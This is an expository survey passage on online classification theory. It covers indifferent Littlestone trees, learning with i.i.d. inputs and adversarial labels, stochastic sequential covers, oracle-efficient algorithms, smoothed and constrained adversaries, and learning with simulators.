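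The relevant trees have an extra property, which Hanneke and Wang call indifference. For each node, all functions that belong to the part of the tree below it must agree on the inputs of all nodes that come earlier in level-by-level order. Labels off the path then give no information about the turns still to come. With two labels, every class that has an infinite tree of either kind also has an indifferent one, but this is not always true with infinitely many labels.

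For example, take an infinite binary tree with a different input at each node. For every finite path, the class contains one function that labels each input on the path 0 or 1, according to the next turn, and labels every other input with the path's length plus one. This class has an infinite Littlestone tree, so an adversary can still defeat any single rule by walking down it. But if the inputs are known in advance, a learner makes only finitely many errors. The label of any input off the function's path reveals the path's length, which leaves finitely many functions. If all inputs lie on one path, the later inputs reveal the turns at the earlier ones.

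For countable input and label spaces, Hanneke and Wang proved that every input process is learnable exactly when the class has no infinite indifferent LCLL (level-constrained Littlestone–Littlestone) tree, the many-label counterpart of a VCL tree. This holds for both noiseless and arbitrary labels. A single rule for all processes still requires the class to have no infinite Littlestone tree, indifferent or not.

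They left open which processes are learnable when some are not. The condition for two labels is no longer necessary, and the doubling sequence is a counterexample for the class of all functions. It can still be learned by memorisation, but for any countable list of experts, some function gives each new value a label that none of the first $2^n$ experts predicts, where $n$ is the last round in which the value occurs.

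## Random inputs with adversarial labels

An adversary who picks every input can continue a binary search forever and defeat every learner of thresholds. In many applications, nobody has that much control over the inputs. Lazaric and Munos, in *Hybrid Stochastic-Adversarial On-line Learning* (2009), describe a company that predicts whether a customer will buy a product. The mix of ages and salaries among its customers hardly changes, so the inputs are close to i.i.d., but tastes may shift without warning when a competitor launches a new product. The learner still competes with a fixed class of two-label functions, but with i.i.d. inputs, a finite VC dimension $d$ is enough for learning, even if the labels are adversarial and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

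### The noiseless baseline

Suppose first that a function in the class generates all the labels. For thresholds, one rule predicts 1 exactly when some earlier input labelled 1 was no larger than the new input. It errs only when the true label is 1 and the new input is smaller than all earlier inputs labelled 1. Since i.i.d. inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, the $t$-th input is the smallest so far of those labelled 1 with probability at most $1/t$. The expected number of errors in $T$ rounds is therefore at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$, or about 9.8 in 10,000 rounds.

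Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) found a counterpart for every class with finite VC dimension. As *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (2023) recounts, their one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error rate of order $d/T$ after $T$ examples, which adds up to order $d \log T$ errors. In round $t$, it does the following:

1. It lists all labellings of the $t$ inputs that functions in the class produce.
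2. It links any two labellings that differ at exactly one input.
3. It gives each link a direction so that at most $d$ links lead away from any labelling. The VC dimension guarantees that this is possible.
4. If the earlier labels leave both labels open for the new input, two linked labellings remain. It predicts according to the one to which the link leads.

At most $d$ links lead away from the true labelling, and the algorithm errs only if the new input belongs to one of them. Because the inputs arrive in random order, the probability of an error is at most $d/t$.

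### Early inputs stand in for later ones

For adversarial labels, Lazaric and Munos proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. They start with a learner that knows all $T$ inputs in advance and groups the functions in the class by the labels they give to these inputs. By Sauer's lemma there are at most $(eT/d)^d$ groups for $T \ge d$, and functions in the same group always make the same errors. Running Hedge on one function from each group therefore gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{dT\ln(eT/d)/2}$, which is Ben-David and colleagues' bound with the VC dimension as $d$. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, it is about 226. As Lazaric and Munos (2012) point out in *Learning with stochastic inputs and adversarial outputs*, this bound does not require random inputs, because the learner knows them in advance.

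A real learner sees only the inputs so far. Lazaric and Munos's algorithm uses these as a substitute:

1. It divides the rounds into epochs, each about as long as all earlier ones together.
2. At the start of an epoch, it groups the functions by the labels they give to the inputs so far and picks one function from each group.
3. It runs Hedge on the chosen functions until the epoch ends.

Suppose we are learning thresholds, 4,096 inputs have arrived, and an epoch of 4,096 more is beginning. Two thresholds in the same group lie between the same two neighbouring old inputs, so they disagree only on new inputs that fall into that gap. If we sort all 8,192 inputs, the order of old and new ones is random, much like a sequence of fair coin flips, and the longest run of new inputs is typically about 12. Therefore, for every threshold, Hedge's list contains one that makes at most about 12 more errors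 in the whole epoch, however the adversary labels the inputs.

For general classes, the proof uses uniform convergence. With high probability, the frequency with which two functions disagree on a sample is close to their true probability of disagreeing, for all pairs of functions at once. Functions that agree on all old inputs therefore rarely disagree on new ones. The resulting bound is looser than the count for thresholds, but of the same order as Hedge's own regret. Its constants are large. For thresholds at 99% confidence, the 2009 bound is still above one error per round after 10,000 rounds and about 0.26 after a million.

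### Exact covers for unknown distributions

The chosen functions match the class only approximately on later inputs, whereas a stochastic sequential cover matches it exactly. The cover is a finite list of prediction rules, each of which may use all inputs up to the current round. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class must agree with some rule on the list in all $T$ rounds. The list must not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

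Wu and Szpankowski (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features*, proved that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a cover $\mathcal G$ with

$$\ln|\mathcal G| \ \le\ 6d\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1t + \ln \Pi(T) + \ln\frac1\delta + \ln 3.$$

Here $\Pi(T)$ is the largest number of ways the class can label $T$ inputs, so the total is of order $d\log T + \log(1/\delta)$. The best earlier bound for general classes was of order $d\log^2 T$. The new bound has the best possible growth in $T$, because for the class of functions that equal 1 at no more than $d$ points of $[0,1]$, every cover has log-size above $d\ln(T/d)$ once $T \ge 2d$.

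For thresholds with $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 1/T$, the cover's log-size is at most about 78. Hedge on this cover has an expected regret of at most about 630, or 0.06 per round, while the 2009 bound is vacuous at this $T$.

The construction assigns an interval to each possible string of labels:

1. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. When a new input arrives and the class allows both labels, it cuts the current interval in two, with one part for each label.
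3. Each rule on the list owns a number from an evenly spaced grid. The rule follows the part that contains its number and predicts the corresponding label.

The list covers a function if the final interval for its labels contains a grid point, so the intervals must not become too short. For thresholds, it would be enough to halve the interval whenever the class allows both labels. This happens only if the new input falls between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, which has probability at most $2/t$ in round $t$. An interval is therefore halved fewer than 20 times on average in 10,000 rounds.

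Halving fails for the class of functions that equal 1 at no more than one point. As long as all labels are 0, a new input can take either label, so the all-zero string's interval is halved every round and ends with length $2^{-T}$. Wu and Szpankowski instead divide the interval in proportion to a weight, the number of sets of inputs whose labels one can flip in any combination without leaving the class. With $t$ inputs, the all-zero string has weight $t+1$, for the empty set and the $t$ single inputs, and a string with a single 1 has weight 2. The all-zero string therefore keeps a share of $(t+1)/(t+3)$ in round $t$, and after 10,000 rounds its interval is still about $6\times10^{-8}$ long. The idea for these weights came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wu and Szpankowski checked the proofs.

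The general proof again uses the random order of the inputs. Each of the first $t$ inputs is equally likely to come last among them, and the logarithmic terms for these $t$ possibilities sum to at most $6d$, so the expected term in round $t$ is at most $6d/t$.

The same weights also give a regret bound for probability forecasts. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster that assigns probability $p$ to the label that occurs loses $-\ln p$, which has no upper limit. Suppose the forecaster competes with every combination of a threshold and two fixed probabilities, one for each side of the threshold. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most about 86, even if the adversary sees all the inputs before choosing any label.

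These small covers do not extend to all functions with values between 0 and 1. The usual substitute for the VC dimension is the pseudo-dimension, which is the VC dimension of the regions under the functions' graphs. Wu and Szpankowski consider the S-shaped functions

$$f_\theta(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta+b)}}, \qquad 0<\theta<1,\ a > 0,$$

whose pseudo-dimension is 1. They proved that any cover accurate to within $1/T$ in every round has a log-size of at least order $\log^2 T$. A single input can split the range of $\theta$ into a number of parts of order $T$, with clearly different function values on each. Further inputs split the chosen part again, which gives a path of ever finer splits that leads to $\theta$. The adversary's distribution is uniform over the inputs on this path. Whenever a draw goes deeper than all earlier ones, which happens about 9.8 times in 10,000 rounds, a rule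 has to guess among all these parts. With two labels, the guess would be between only two. The lower bound concerns covers, and the best regret for logistic regression with unknown i.i.d. inputs remains open.

### Algorithms that use only an optimisation oracle

Hedge must track every function on its list. For $d = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, Sauer's lemma allows about $2\times10^{34}$ of them. In practice, people instead train a classifier by searching for the function with the smallest total loss on weighted examples. An optimisation oracle is a procedure that solves this problem for a given class. The question is whether a learner can achieve the same regret with few oracle calls and without storing a list.

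Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, gave a positive answer for a restricted adversary. In each round, the adversary must pick a labelling function from a known class $\mathcal R$ before the input appears, and the learner sees the whole function afterwards. The regret depends on the richness of the class of losses formed by pairing a function in $\mathcal H$ with one in $\mathcal R$. If this class is two-valued and has VC dimension $d^*$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d^*T} + \sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{T\log T}$ for a fixed confidence level. The bound is useless if $\mathcal R$ contains all functions.

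Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, removed the restriction and solved a problem that Lazaric and Munos had left open in 2012. Their learner follows a perturbed leader:

1. For each earlier input, it draws a fresh Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation $4\sqrt{\ln T}$.
2. It adjusts the past loss of each function by subtracting the numbers that belong to inputs where the function equals 1.
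3. It asks the oracle for the function with the smallest adjusted loss and predicts that function's label for the new input.

An adversary can exploit this learner only when functions with nearly the smallest adjusted loss disagree on the new input. For thresholds, the noise adds up to a random walk along the interval, and two distant points of the walk are rarely both close to its minimum. The proof shows that, in general, a new input falls in the region of disagreement with probability of order $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors.

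| Algorithm | What the labels may depend on | Order of the regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaric and Munos | Current input and the past | $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ | Hedge on up to $(eT/d)^d$ functions |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | The past, through a function in $\mathcal R$ | $\sqrt{d^*T}+\sqrt{dT}+\sqrt{T\log T}$ | Order $T^2$ oracle calls in total |
| Buzaglo and Hazan | Current input and the past | $\sqrt{dT\log(1+T/d)}\,\log^2T$ | One oracle call per round |

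An earlier oracle-based algorithm for unrestricted labels had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, which is larger than Buzaglo and Hazan's bound for long games. But their bound includes a factor of $\log^2 T$, which is about 85 for 10,000 rounds. Even with a leading constant of 1, their bound for thresholds would exceed 25,000 errors in those 10,000 rounds.

### Adversaries with partial control over the inputs

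Spammers influence what a filter sees without controlling it fully. Smoothed online learning models this by letting the adversary choose a new distribution $\mu_t$ for each input after seeing the past, subject to

$$\mu_t(A) \le \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for every measurable set } A.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is a fixed base distribution and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\mu_0$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, no set can have more than ten times its uniform probability. This stops the binary search, because after ten halvings the thresholds that still fit the labels lie in an interval of length 1/1,024, and the next input falls there with probability at most about 1%. For a known base distribution, the expected number of errors with noiseless labels is of order $d\log(T/\sigma)$, up to logarithmic factors in $T$.

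Blanchard and Kpotufe consider an arbitrary family $\mathcal U$ of distributions from which the adversary chooses in each round. They ask for which pairs of a function class and a family some learner has regret $o(T)$ against every such adversary. For adversaries who react to the learner, the answer uses a level for each finite set of labelled examples, given a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

- The set has level at least 0 if some function in the class fits it.
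- It has level at least $k$ if some distribution in $\mathcal U$ gives probability at least $\varepsilon$ to inputs that one can add with either label and still have a set of level at least $k-1$.

Learning is possible exactly when the levels are bounded for every $\varepsilon$, whether the labels are noiseless or arbitrary. With noiseless labels, the learner predicts the label that leaves the higher level, much as Littlestone's algorithm does. The learner's expected number of errors is at most of order $\varepsilon T + k(\varepsilon)$, where $k(\varepsilon)$ is the highest level. This level is the Littlestone dimension when $\mathcal U$ contains all distributions, and is at most of order $d\log(2d/\varepsilon)$ when $\mathcal U$ contains only one.

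If the adversary must fix all distributions and labelling functions in advance, the condition for classes of finite VC dimension uses binary trees instead. Each internal node has a mixture of distributions from $\mathcal U$, and each branch has a function from the class. Under a node's mixture, the functions on its two branches must disagree with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and each function farther down a branch must disagree with that branch's function with probability at most $\varepsilon/3$. Learning is possible exactly when such trees have bounded depth for every $\varepsilon$.

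For thresholds, both conditions reduce to the same simple one. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the inputs between them, so only intervals matter. A family is learnable for thresholds exactly when there are a distribution $\mu_0$ and a function $\rho$, with $\rho(z)\to0$ as $z \to 0$, such that

$$\mu(I) \le \rho(\mu_0(I)) \quad\text{for every interval } I \text{ and every } \mu \in \mathcal U.$$

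The family of all point masses fails this test. Given infinitely many disjoint intervals, each has a point mass that assigns it probability 1, but the intervals' probabilities under $\mu_0$ must tend to zero. The rule from the noiseless baseline, which stores the smallest input labelled 1, succeeds with noiseless labels under every family that passes the test, and it requires no knowledge of the family.

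In February 2026, Blanchard and colleagues showed that a family allows learning for all classes of finite VC dimension exactly when it is generalised smooth, meaning that the last inequality holds for all measurable sets instead of only intervals. This requirement is stronger. For each prime $p$, take the uniform distribution on the fractions $1/p, 2/p, \ldots, (p-1)/p$. For large $p$, these fractions are spread evenly, so short intervals have small probability, and the family meets the condition for thresholds. But different primes give disjoint sets of fractions, each with probability 1 under its own distribution, so the family is not generalised smooth.

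An adversary can exploit this through a different ordering of the inputs. Suppose we assign each prime its own rational number, using every rational, and let the function $f_r$ equal 1 on the fractions whose prime is assigned a number at most $r$. This class also has VC dimension 1. The adversary can now run a binary search over the rationals by choosing primes, even though the exact fraction in each round is random. Blanchard and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that generalised smoothness is necessary.

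They also prove that a weak guarantee implies a strong one. Suppose that for every class of thresholds, under any ordering of the inputs, some rule has an expected error rate that tends to zero, however slowly, when the labels are noiseless. Then the family $\mathcal U$ is generalised smooth, and every class of finite VC dimension has a regret bound for arbitrary labels that holds after a stated number of rounds. The two guarantees are linked by the largest probability that any distribution in $\mathcal U$ gives to a set $A$, which must tend to zero as $A$ shrinks to the empty set. CS requires the same continuity of upper frequencies.

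For a known family, the regret depends on the fragmentation number $N(\varepsilon)$, the largest number of disjoint sets that can each have probability at least $\varepsilon$ under some distribution in $\mathcal U$. For every $\varepsilon$, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d\,T\ln\!\big(T\,N(\varepsilon)\big)} + \varepsilon T.$$

Under smoothed adversaries, $N(\varepsilon)$ is at most $1/(\sigma\varepsilon)$, or 1,000 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the family is unknown and the labels are noiseless, a learner can always predict with a function that fits the data so far. If the labels are arbitrary, it can use an algorithm called R-Cover. The bounds for both methods grow like a power of $N(\varepsilon)$ instead of its logarithm, because the family is unknown.

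### Labels chosen after the inputs

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) allows any joint distribution of the inputs, but gives the learner a simulator that produces independent copies of the whole input sequence. If the labels come from a function in the class that is fixed before the inputs are drawn, $T$ simulated sequences are enough for an expected number of errors of order $d\log T$, as with i.i.d. inputs. The learner trains one classifier for each way the class can label a sample of simulated inputs, then runs Hedge on these classifiers.

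Inputs that follow a random path down the binary-search tree show how much depends on when nature fixes the function. The first input is 1/2, and a fair coin toss decides at each step whether the search goes left or right.

Suppose nature fixes the threshold in advance. In each round, the path turns away from the threshold with probability 1/2. After that turn, all later inputs lie on the same side of the threshold, and the rule that tracks the smallest input labelled 1 makes no further errors. This rule therefore makes at most two errors on average, however long the game lasts.

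Now suppose nature draws the path first, then places the threshold where the path ends. This is the random binary search of the previous section, with fair coin tosses as labels. Every learner, even one that knows the exact input distribution, errs half the time on average, while the chosen threshold makes no errors.

This is also a question of when we choose the comparison function. Let $E_T(h)$ be the number of errors that $h$ makes in $T$ rounds. One can compare the learner's expected errors with either

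$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[E_T(h)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}E_T(h)\Big].$$

The left-hand standard fixes $h$ before the data, while the right-hand one lets $h$ depend on them. In the example with coin-toss labels, every threshold fixed in advance errs in exactly $T/2$ rounds on average, because the label is independent of the inputs so far. The learner makes no more mistakes on average than any of these thresholds, but its regret under the right-hand standard is $T/2$. Blanchard and Kpotufe use the left-hand standard for adversaries who plan everything in advance and the right-hand one for those who react.

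The choice matters much less with i.i.d. inputs. Wu and Szpankowski's cover matches all functions in the class at once, so it works even if the adversary knows every future input before it picks the first label. The adversary can choose labels to suit the inputs, but it cannot make the next input fall where its last label left the learner uncertain. For the class of all measurable functions, the choice matters even with i.i.d. inputs, as in the earlier example with uniform inputs and coin-toss labels.

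Fixing the labelling function in advance is not enough if it lies outside the class. Voitovych and colleagues show this with a process that Nature sets up in three steps:

1. Divide $[0,1]$ into 100 intervals and draw one random search path within each.
2. Fix a labelling function that agrees with a suitable threshold on each path.
3. Pick one of the 100 paths at random and show its inputs.

For every path, some threshold fits all the labels. With probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, none of the 100 simulated sequences matches the actual path, and the learner then errs half the time. Its regret on the right-hand standard is therefore at least about $0.18\,T$. A threshold fixed in advance falls in only one of the intervals and errs about half the time on the other paths.

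A stronger simulator, which can continue from the inputs seen so far, solves this problem. The first input reveals which path the inputs follow, and the simulator can then list all later inputs. In general, such a simulator allows a regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for arbitrary labels, even if they depend on past inputs and predictions. However, the labels must not depend on future inputs, and the random binary search violates this condition because each label reveals where the next input will be.
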